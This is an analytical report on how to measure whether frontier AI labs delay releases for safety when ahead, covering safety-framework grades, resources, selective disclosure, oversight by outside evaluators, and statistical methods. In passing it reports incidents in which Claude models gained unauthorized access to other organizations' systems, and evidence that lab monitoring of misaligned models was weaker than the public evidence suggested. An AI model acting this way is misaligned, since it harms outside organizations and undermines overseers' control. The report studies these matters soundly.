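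Companies also don't always do what they promise in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which had committed to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4, released in July 2025, also exceeded the specific capability thresholds for cyber evaluations in an earlier draft of xAI's framework. The final framework, published that August, did not include the draft's thresholds. SaferAI scores the text of a framework, so it can overrate a company that breaks its promises and underrate a careful one that writes little down.

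A company's safety policy grade can be a poor measure of its willingness to wait, as Anthropic's grades show. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+. Anthropic then dropped its pause commitment, and one reviewer for the summer edition wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the grade rose to a B-, because the reviewers liked the new document's detailed definitions, threat modelling and provisions for outside review. These are real merits, but anyone who took the higher grade to mean that Anthropic had become more willing to spend a lead on safety would have been wrong.

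Overall scores hide such changes even more. Anthropic scored 2.67 in winter and 2.66 in summer, although in between it gave up its pledge and held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. An analyst would want to record those two events separately, since they point in opposite directions. Letter grades can mislead too. OpenAI fell from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, in an edition with two new indicators and a new reviewer.

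The scores are still useful. A specific promise gives outsiders something to check a lab's conduct against, and it can have legal weight. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A lab that has promised to wait is also probably somewhat more likely to wait. But a score is only evidence about a lab's rule, so an analyst still needs evidence about how the lab handled a particular model.

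### Staff, computing power and papers

Resources may be a better guide, because staff and chips that go to safety can't also be building the next model, but promised resources may not arrive. The most famous commitment of this kind came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never got the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

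Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, outsiders would have had trouble confirming it. The company could have meant a fifth of its 2023 chips for the whole four years, or a fifth of one year's computing spread over four, which is 5% a year. An amount fixed in 2023 also becomes a smaller share of the total as a lab grows. If the lab's computing power triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two.

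No leading lab seems to have published a comparable share since. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+". Anthropic has disclosed some staff moves, such as the 150 or so product engineers it reassigned in 2026, but calculating a share also requires the number already working on safety and the total technical staff.

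Labs disclose more about the money they give to outsiders. Google DeepMind has a fund of $5 million to $15 million a year for safety research, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but that sum covers health as well as "AI resilience". Such grants can do a lot of good, but they hardly delay a lab's next release.

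For publications there are at least proper counts. Stein-Perlman listed the companies' research relevant to extreme risks up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended the list to the end of May 2026:

| Period | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
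| January to May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 |

The institute found no qualifying publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic would finish the year with about 19 publications, Google DeepMind with 17 and OpenAI with 12. The apparent recovery at Google DeepMind and OpenAI could be real, or it may result from the institute's staff including papers that Stein-Perlman would have left out. A count also doesn't reflect the work behind each paper, which could be a month for two people or a year for twenty.

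Turning the count of safety papers into a share of all publications would make it a worse measure. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, so the safety share is 20%. If the lab then keeps 60 of the others secret from its rivals, the share rises to 50%, even though the lab is doing no more safety work than before.

### What counts as safety research

Labs use the label "safety" for very different kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), from longer-term research. Z.ai gave the only headcount in the survey, but the team it described works on product safety, so the figure mostly doesn't cover the research the question was about.

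An invented lab with 1,000 technical staff shows how much depends on the definition:

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | 40 | 4% |
| Also staff who build classifiers and test for misuse | 100 | 10% |
| Also the information security team | 200 | 20% |
| Also staff who run post-training | 350 | 35% |

The last row is generous, but a lab could defend it because the same post-training can make a model both more useful and less likely to help with crimes, as happened with GPT-4. If the lab also has 2,000 non-technical employees, the first row becomes 1.3% of all staff, so two labs with identical teams could honestly report 1% and 35%.

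Computing power is no easier to divide between safety and other work. OpenAI told the institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a frontier-class model running at maximum reasoning effort. That must use a lot of computing power, and accountants might disagree about whether to count it as safety or as an ordinary cost of running agents that still need supervision.

People also disagree about which research makes AI safer. The publication list includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but one of the institute's reviewers argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The list excludes papers on hallucinations (confident false statements by a model), though a hospital might consider hallucinations the most important safety problem. It seems better to compare labs by reporting narrow categories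 of work and letting readers add up the ones they care about.

### No tracker joins the lead to the caution

The next table shows what each source records about individual models or labs. It omits the Transparency Index because the index's dates and figures depend on what each company chose to report.

| Source | Training dates | Testing windows | Release dates | Reasons for delay | Resources | Rivals' capabilities |
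|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No | Longest one, in broad bands | No | No | Papers, grants, one headcount | Only to choose companies |
| SaferAI and METR, on frameworks | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Lab Watch | No | No | No | No | Papers | No |
| Chen's compilation | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Epoch's capability index | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Labs' system cards | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
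| News reports and leaks | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The institute's survey comes closest to providing what a study of delays needs, but the answers are coarse. Two companies reported that their longest continuous outside test lasted more than two weeks, which could mean 15 days or 20. The survey also covers whether outside tests finished before broad internal deployment began, information that is missing for most models. OpenAI said its outside tests finished only after that deployment had begun, while another company said its tests finished before.

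The survey tables also need careful reading. Their list of models still includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although OpenAI answered for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic referred to Claude Opus 4.7. The institute also asked whether companies had released the same version they tested, but it printed the same answer, about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, under both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so OpenAI's actual answer is unknown.

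None of these trackers combines measures of a lab's lead and its caution. The institute used a capability leaderboard from the website Arena to decide which companies to include, but capability played no part in the grades. Stanford HAI reports, as two industry-wide trends, that the leading models are nearly indistinguishable and that labs are disclosing less.

Seven companies appear both in the institute's July index and in the August ranking by Epoch's capability scores. Their order is the same in both, except for Meta, which is last of the seven in capability and fourth in safety. This pattern could arise because a lead gives a company room to be careful, because the richest labs can afford more testers and policy writers, or because stronger models force their makers to take more precautions. With only seven companies and no dates, we can't choose between these explanations, and the match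 doesn't show that any company delayed a release.

### The record each model would need

A better dataset would have one record per model instead of one grade per company. Each record should begin when pretraining ends, whether or not the lab ever releases the model. Otherwise the dataset would miss the models that a lab holds back the longest.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identity | The base model, the checkpoint that each evaluator tested and the checkpoint that the public got |
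| Training | Start and end of pretraining, and the end of each round of post-training |
| Readiness | The first day the lab had a version it could have sold |
| Internal use | First use by any staff, first broad use and first use in AI research |
| Outside testing | For each evaluator, the dates of access, days worked, usage cap and whether it answered its questions |
| Release | Dates of limited and general release, for each product |
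| Planned dates | Every release date the lab set, the day it changed the date and its reason at the time |
| Work before release | Start and end of each safety, product and server task, and which tasks had to wait for others |
| Resources | Staff days and computing power by narrow category of work, with the lab's totals |
| Nearest rival | The lab's estimate at the time, and later the date on which a rival matched the model on a named measure |
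| Evidence | Who supplied each entry, and whether anyone outside the lab checked it |

Some fields need an explanation as well as a number. For example, METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, and a blank entry might suggest that OpenAI had refused access. According to OpenAI's survey answer, METR had early access but declined to evaluate the model because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

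Planned dates would probably be the most valuable addition. In the invented example, suppose that on 1 March the lab planned to launch on 21 March, and that on 15 March it moved the launch to 1 May because a safeguard had failed a test. The log would then show a safety delay of 41 days. However, a lab that schedules its safety work from the start might plan for 1 May all along, and its log would show no delay even though it was at least as careful. The record therefore also needs the individual tasks, so that an analyst could work out when the lab would have launched without the safety work.

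A lab that expected outsiders to read the log could also record an unrealistically early release date, then get credit for a delay when it released later. An auditor could guard against this by receiving each entry on the day the lab makes it and checking the plan against server orders and marketing bookings.

Labs would object, with some justification, to publishing much of this while a model is new, because a rival could use it to predict the next launch. Labs could give the full record to an auditor immediately and publish it after the successor comes out, when the old launch plans matter less. METR has already worked with confidential figures from Anthropic. Most of the dates should be easy to supply, because a company that coordinates hundreds of people around a launch has to write them down. But a lab may not have made an estimate of its nearest rival, and it has an obvious reason to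 adjust one afterwards, so that entry needs a date stamp most.

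## How should missing and selective disclosure be handled?

Labs publish only some of the facts needed to measure whether they spent a lead on safety, and they choose which ones. This selective disclosure means the published cases are not a fair sample of what labs do. An analyst can't recover the missing facts by averaging the available ones, but can often work out how much the missing facts could change the answer.

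### Who decides what outsiders see

Labs gain from looking careful. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A company in that position has a motive to exaggerate its caution, even if its concern is genuine.

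A lab can also have reasons to hide caution. If it announces a delay, rivals learn that a stronger model exists and roughly when to expect it, and customers may ask what went wrong. Some labs that disclose no delay may therefore have waited longer than labs that announce one.

Outside evaluators can report only on labs that give them access. Four companies took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside frontier labs, so it covers no other labs. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an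 audit.

In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. This public criticism is evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever it is shown, though outsiders would not see a disagreement that a lab had suppressed.

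Leaks are more likely to concern dramatic events, since few people would risk their jobs to reveal that a lab's testing went as planned. News coverage is selective too, even when the lab has published everything. Most reports on Anthropic's August risk report led with its higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was an eleven-month gap in the company's biological safeguards.

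### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news about a product. The seller must know the product's quality, be able to prove it at no cost, and be unable to lie about it, and the buyers must know all this.

Suppose many labs have each delayed a model for safety by 0 to 28 days, with every length equally common, and all of them want to look careful. If none publishes its figure, outsiders assume the average, 14 days, so every lab with a longer delay gains by publishing. The labs that remain silent then average 7 days, and those with longer delays gain by publishing too. The average for the rest falls to 3.5 days, then to 1.75, and so on until every lab that delayed at all has a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Outsiders can then infer that a lab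 that stays silent did not delay.

Voluntary disclosure stays incomplete if publishing harms the publisher, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose that publishing hurts a lab as much as looking 5 days less careful would. Every lab with a delay below 10 days then stays silent, and the silent labs average 5 days. A lab with an 8-day delay, for example, would end up as if it had shown 3 days, so it does better to stay silent and be taken for average. If the harm equals 10 days, every lab below 20 days stays silent. At 14 days or more, no lab publishes, and silence reveals nothing.

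Ronald Dye found another obstacle in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether the information exists. Suppose disclosure is again free, but a quarter of the labs never worked out their safety delay and can't prove that they didn't. The labs that know their figure now publish it only if it is above 9⅓ days. Half of the silent labs are hiding short delays, which average about 4.7 days. The other half have no figure, and their true delays average 14 days. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so they judge every silent lab by the overall average of 9⅓ days, and a lab below that level does better by staying silent.

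Sometimes a lab doesn't disclose an incident because it doesn't know about it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. It would have been wrong to treat the fourth incident's absence from the July disclosure as concealment.

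People may also draw the wrong conclusion when information is withheld because it is unfavorable. In experiments published in 2021 by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, the people receiving information were not suspicious enough of those who withheld it.

### Legitimate secrets

Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what companies could disclose before a large training run, including the expected start and end dates. Those dates could help rivals, and details of security measures could help attackers. He suggests giving governments the information that is too risky or commercially sensitive to publish.

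Disclosure theory helps an analyst decide how suspicious to be about each missing fact:

| Missing fact | Does the lab have it? | Cost of publishing it | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's days of access | Yes | Low once the model is out | Probably a short period |
| End of pretraining | Yes | High until the next model is out, then low | Little at first, more later |
| First internal use in AI research | Probably | High at first | Little at first, more later |
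| Counterfactual release date | Often not | Moderate | Almost nothing |
| Misbehavior during internal use | Not always | High | Little without an outside check |

These are judgments, and a particular lab may have an unusual reason for secrecy. The first row also assumes that the lab wants to look careful. But if a lab publishes the testing time for one model and omits it for the next without giving a new reason for secrecy, it seems reasonable to suspect that the time got shorter.

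### How much the missing cases could matter

An analyst who doesn't want to guess why a lab is silent can calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing figures allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys and other incomplete data.

In an invented example, labs release 20 models and report the testing window for 8 of them. Those 8 windows average 14 days, for a total of 112 days. The other 12 windows were each between 0 and 28 days. If all 12 were 0, the average for the 20 releases is 112 / 20, or 5.6 days. If all 12 were 28, the total is 448 days and the average is 22.4 days.

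| Assumption about the 12 missing windows | Average for all 20 |
|---|---|
| All 0 days | 5.6 days |
| Same average as the reported ones | 14 days |
| All 28 days | 22.4 days |
| Between 0 and 14 days each | 5.6 to 14 days |
| Between 0 and 60 days each | 5.6 to 41.6 days |

The estimate would be about 5.6 days under full unravelling and about 14 days if silence were unrelated to testing time. The fourth row is a compromise for someone who thinks silent labs rarely test for longer than the average reporting lab.

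The range is wide because 60% of the figures are missing. Each further figure that a lab publishes narrows it by 1.4 days, whether the window was long or short. An analyst can also work backwards from an overall average. For it to reach 10 days, the 12 missing windows would have to average at least 7.3 days, and a reader can judge whether that is plausible.

The upper limit depends heavily on the assumed maximum of 28 days. A proportion doesn't require that assumption. If one of the 8 reported windows meets the four-week norm, between 1 and 13 of the 20 releases met it (5% to 65%), depending on the 12 unreported windows. Neither method can account for models that a lab never released.

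### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows that withheld evidence changed the reviewers' view. The reviewers, who work at METR, were examining Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic had called the risk very low in February.

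The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but the company made no cuts. The reviewers changed some wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback, but none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on the claims that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm misaligned models might otherwise do. The report also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes.

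METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

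The finding about monitoring is more relevant to how a lab uses its lead than the overall rating is. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is low-risk even if the lab rushed it out, but good monitoring takes time and staff. The public evidence made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was, and an outsider who assumed that the omitted examples were unfavorable would have been right.

Withheld evidence won't always be bad news. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, so the gaps do not clearly point to bad news. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If a reviewer also reports which way the hidden evidence points, as METR did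 in October, readers can adjust their view without learning what that evidence is.

### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, for public safety, for privacy, or for reasons it does not list. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, which may be very general. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, but until July 2026 all regular-clearance staff received it.

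Anthropic must get a full external review only if the report both covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. "Highly capable" again refers to the threshold for automated AI research. "Significantly redacted" means that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review at any time, but that review may be private.

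In a full review, Anthropic may withhold material from the reviewers only for legal reasons. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are justified and whether they affect any disagreement. Reviewers must keep secrets such as a model's size but are otherwise free to publish, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. These terms are better than METR's in October, when Anthropic held a veto. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or live with, date or be related to its staff, but friendships do not disqualify them.

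The policy leaves much internal deployment uncovered. A risk report must include an unreleased model only if Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of the model within 30 days of that decision. It doesn't have to reveal when staff began using the model, so outsiders could learn that the model exists without being able to work out how long Anthropic has had it.

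### What the law requires

Anthropic wrote these rules for itself and can change them. Legislators in California, New York and the EU have made some disclosure compulsory.

| Rules | In force | For the public | For officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risk from internal use |
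| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A safety framework, and a report on each model that goes on the EU market |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says both states already require safety frameworks and system cards. Both legislatures have passed the laws, but New York's does not take effect until January.

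SB 53 requires the most from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes the release date and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They do not have to disclose when training ended or how many days the evaluators had.

The law covers internal deployment. A large developer's framework must explain how the company handles catastrophic risk from using its own models. The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see these summaries. A framework can also mention internal use without committing the company to much. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin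 complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

European officials probably learn more about dates. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. The AI Office can also ask for technical documentation that includes the training time. But the code ties the report on a model to its arrival on the EU market, so a lab that keeps a model for its own staff probably doesn't have to file one.

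A lab could therefore obey all three sets of rules while publishing only one of the dates needed to calculate a release gap, the release date itself. Officials may hold some of the other dates. Sixteen companies promised public transparency in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, except for commercial information too sensitive to justify disclosure. Belfield observes that the commitments still expect companies to share that information with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

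### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei wants outsiders to work inside the labs, where they could see much of what the public can't. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These are people from outside organizations such as METR who would have continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators.

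On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for frontier AI legislation, including a requirement for embedded evaluators. Congress has passed little on the subject, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the debate to change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

Embedded evaluators would address Dye's problem because they could check whether a record exists. They could also confirm a date without publishing it, so disclosure would do the lab less harm. Gyges fears that a lab could revoke evaluators' access after a bad report, which a law guaranteeing access would prevent. The law would still have to deal with conflicts of interest. In June, Anthropic proposed rules against "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient reviewer. According to The Decoder, a system would rate evaluators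 and assign them to companies.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to verify safety claims. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to having evaluators certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to asking them about a delay, because an embedded evaluator doesn't need a theory of misalignment to record when a training run ended, or that a launch plan changed the day after a failed test.

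### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Until evaluators can do this routinely, an analyst has to weigh evidence that varies widely in quality. The table ranks that evidence roughly from hardest to easiest to fake.

| Evidence | What faking it would take | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that anyone can check, such as a release date | Practically impossible | They reveal little about what happened before release |
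| Money or sales that the lab gave up | The lab would have to bear the real cost | The reason may not have been safety |
| Internal records that an evaluator has inspected | Consistent false records, or a dishonest evaluator | The lab may choose which records to show |
| Statements that carry legal penalties | Accepting the risk of fines or lawsuits | Careful wording can be true and misleading |
| Specific dates in a system card | A lie that staff or partners could expose | The lab may date only its longest tests |
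| Admissions that embarrass the lab | Little effort, but the lab has no obvious motive | A small admission can distract from a larger problem |
| Leaks | One determined source | The source may know only part of the story |
| General claims to be cautious | Nothing | Almost everything |

The order within the middle rows depends on the case. SB 53's maximum fine, which also applies to false statements about catastrophic risk, is small for a leading lab. A false statement in a stock-market filing could lead to much more expensive lawsuits from investors. A lab can easily invent a single date, but Belfield points out that training time, computing power, the amount of data and expected capability should be consistent with each other. A lab that falsified one of them might have to falsify the rest.

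Amodei relies on the second kind of evidence when he defends Anthropic's record by listing commercially costly decisions, including strict biological safeguards, the delay to Claude Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a donation of 5% of the company's stock. Mowshowitz agrees that these had a substantial cost but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. Calvin's opposing list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei calls such spending ordinary business, but it is also costly and is evidence that Anthropic intends to keep moving fast.

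Embarrassing admissions deserve more weight than their place in the table might suggest. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several from the August report, including a case where unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's favorable view of the August report depends on Anthropic not having silently left out something worse. The gap in biological safeguards is also an admission, and it qualifies an item on Amodei's list. Anthropic built strict filters and lost business because of them, but for eleven months it did not run them on its contractors' chats.

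## Would the lab have waited anyway?

An analyst needs to know when the lab would have released the model if it had not spent time on safety. Even a lab that hid nothing could not publish that date, because that release never happened. If three months pass between training and release, the lab may have been careful, but the model may also have been unfinished, or the lab may have lacked the servers to run it.

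Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a patient would have recovered without a drug, and they solve it by giving the drug to only some patients. Nobody can run such a trial on AI labs, so an analyst has to find a comparison in existing data. The best one so far comes from a study of a different kind of delay.

### Late arrivals in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers recorded whether each model was released later in the EU and the UK than in the US, or not released there at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for any delay or non-release.

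GovAI found that 11% of the 375 releases reached the EU late or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK. The dataset contains 68 such cases. It seems to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since the percentages work out to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, including computing shortages, missing language support and unfinished products.

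Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory obstacle to releasing frontier AI in Europe, especially where companies trained on personal data. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act delayed releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

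Claude 3 Opus shows why the comparison works. Its web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, at a time when the model ranked highest on Epoch's capability index. Developers in the EU could use the model through the API on the same day as developers in the US. So the model was ready, and the delay had to do with offering the web app in Europe.

GovAI's dates are more reliable than the causes it assigns, which rest partly on what companies chose to say. When Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model from the EU, it blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. That may well be true, but a company that wants looser rules has a reason to say it. Press coverage can also make a tentative judgment sound more certain. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute,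 2026) begins by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules, but later gives the count of 56 out of 68 for regulation of all kinds.

### What carries over to safety delays

A safety delay usually holds a model back everywhere. Suppose the lab in the invented example, which had its model ready on 1 March, releases it in the US on 1 May and in the EU on 11 July. GovAI's method would find a 71-day delay in the EU. It would miss the 41-day safety delay before 1 May, because that delay postponed the US release too. OpenAI's months of safety work on GPT-4 would count as zero for the same reason.

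The method works better for staged releases, where it compares groups of customers instead of regions. GPT-5.6 reached about 20 organisations 13 days before the public, so the model evidently worked well enough for some customers by the earlier date. Such cases are becoming more important. GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or UK, but it found several models that labs gave only to selected users. Comparing customers still reveals nothing about the wait before the first group got access, and serving the public takes more computing power than serving 20 organisations.

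Researchers can also use public sources to assign causes to safety delays, but this is riskier than for regulatory delays. A regulatory delay often leaves evidence outside the company, such as a regulator's inquiry or a product missing from one region. The only evidence for a safety delay may be the lab's own statement, and the lab gets credit for delaying a release for safety. Recording only the main cause can also misstate how long the safety delay was. If a model arrives 60 days late, 35 of them because of safety tests and 25 because of a server shortage, a researcher who records only the main cause will attribute all 60 days to safety.

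### Comparing a lab's gaps when ahead and when level

If a lab spends its lead on safety, the gaps between its releases should be longer when it is ahead than when a rival is level with it. An analyst could compare the lab's average gap in each situation.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and advance one step, or choose Unsafe and advance 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

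That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes players' first-round choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. Being ahead doesn't seem to have made players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, which makes sense when Unsafe is faster. A lab may likewise be ahead *because* it rushed its earlier models, so it is better to compare a lab with its own past than with the labs behind it.

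Even then, the comparison measures how the lab responds to a lead, not how long it delays for safety. A lab that spends 40 days on safety whether or not it is ahead would show no difference. A lab that is ahead can also take longer over everything, including pricing and marketing, so its gaps might lengthen without any extra safety work. And a model that puts a lab ahead is likely to be more dangerous than the one before it, so the lab might have tested it for longer even with a rival close behind.

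There are also very few models to compare. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) tracked how often eight frontier labs advanced on a set of benchmarks between 2023 and 2026, and found typical intervals of 2.57 to 4.75 months, or roughly two and a half to five advances per lab per year. Leads are rarer than advances. Of the seven models listed earlier that topped Epoch's index, OpenAI made five and Google and Anthropic made one each, so Anthropic's "ahead" group would contain only Claude Fable 5.

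### Difference-in-differences

A lab's gaps may also grow for reasons that affect the whole industry, such as a chip shortage. Difference-in-differences removes these shared changes by subtracting the change at other labs from the change at the lab being studied. The figures below are invented.

| | Average gap before | Average gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that takes the lead | 40 days | 90 days | +50 days |
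| Other labs | 45 days | 50 days | +5 days |
| Difference between the changes | | | 45 days |

The estimate that taking the lead added 45 days to the lab's gap assumes that the gap would otherwise have grown by 5 days, as it did at the other labs. It also assumes that nothing else that affects gaps happened to this lab alone, and that its lead didn't change how the other labs behaved. The analyst must also count from the same stage of training at every lab, both before and after the lab took the lead.

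Each of these conditions could easily fail:

| What really happened in the invented case | Days added by the lead |
|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 45 |
| The other labs would have gone to 60 days, but rushed because they had fallen behind | 35 |
| The new model needed 20 more days of ordinary post-training | 25 |
| A server shortage at this lab held up the launch by 30 days | 15 |
| All three of these complications | −15 |

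In the last row, the lab waited 15 days *less* than it would have without the lead, although it appears from the raw figures to have waited 45 days more. Even if 45 days were correct, it would not be the safety delay, because some of the original 40 days may have gone to safety and some of the extra days may have gone to unhurried launch work.

Even if all the conditions hold, the estimate still comes from one lab that took the lead once. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) explains that the uncertainty is then hard to quantify, because there is only one estimate from the group that changed. Standard software will still report a margin of error, but it will usually be far too small.

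Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated the problem with 100 comparison units and no real effect. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 84% of the time when only one unit was treated. The rate was 35% with two treated units and still 15% with five. The usual formula estimates how much the treated group varies from that group's data alone. When the group has only one observation, that observation equals the group's average, so the estimated variation is zero.

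Some methods avoid this by assuming that the leading lab's gaps vary as much as other labs' gaps do, or by estimating the variation from the leading lab's own earlier releases. The second approach usually requires many earlier releases and a lab whose habits have not changed, and frontier labs meet neither condition. Another option is a permutation test, in which the analyst treats each lab in turn as the one that took the lead and checks how unusual the real result looks. With eight labs, the real leader will have the largest change one time in eight by chance, so the test can't produce a p-value below 12.5%. Reaching 5% would take 20 labs.

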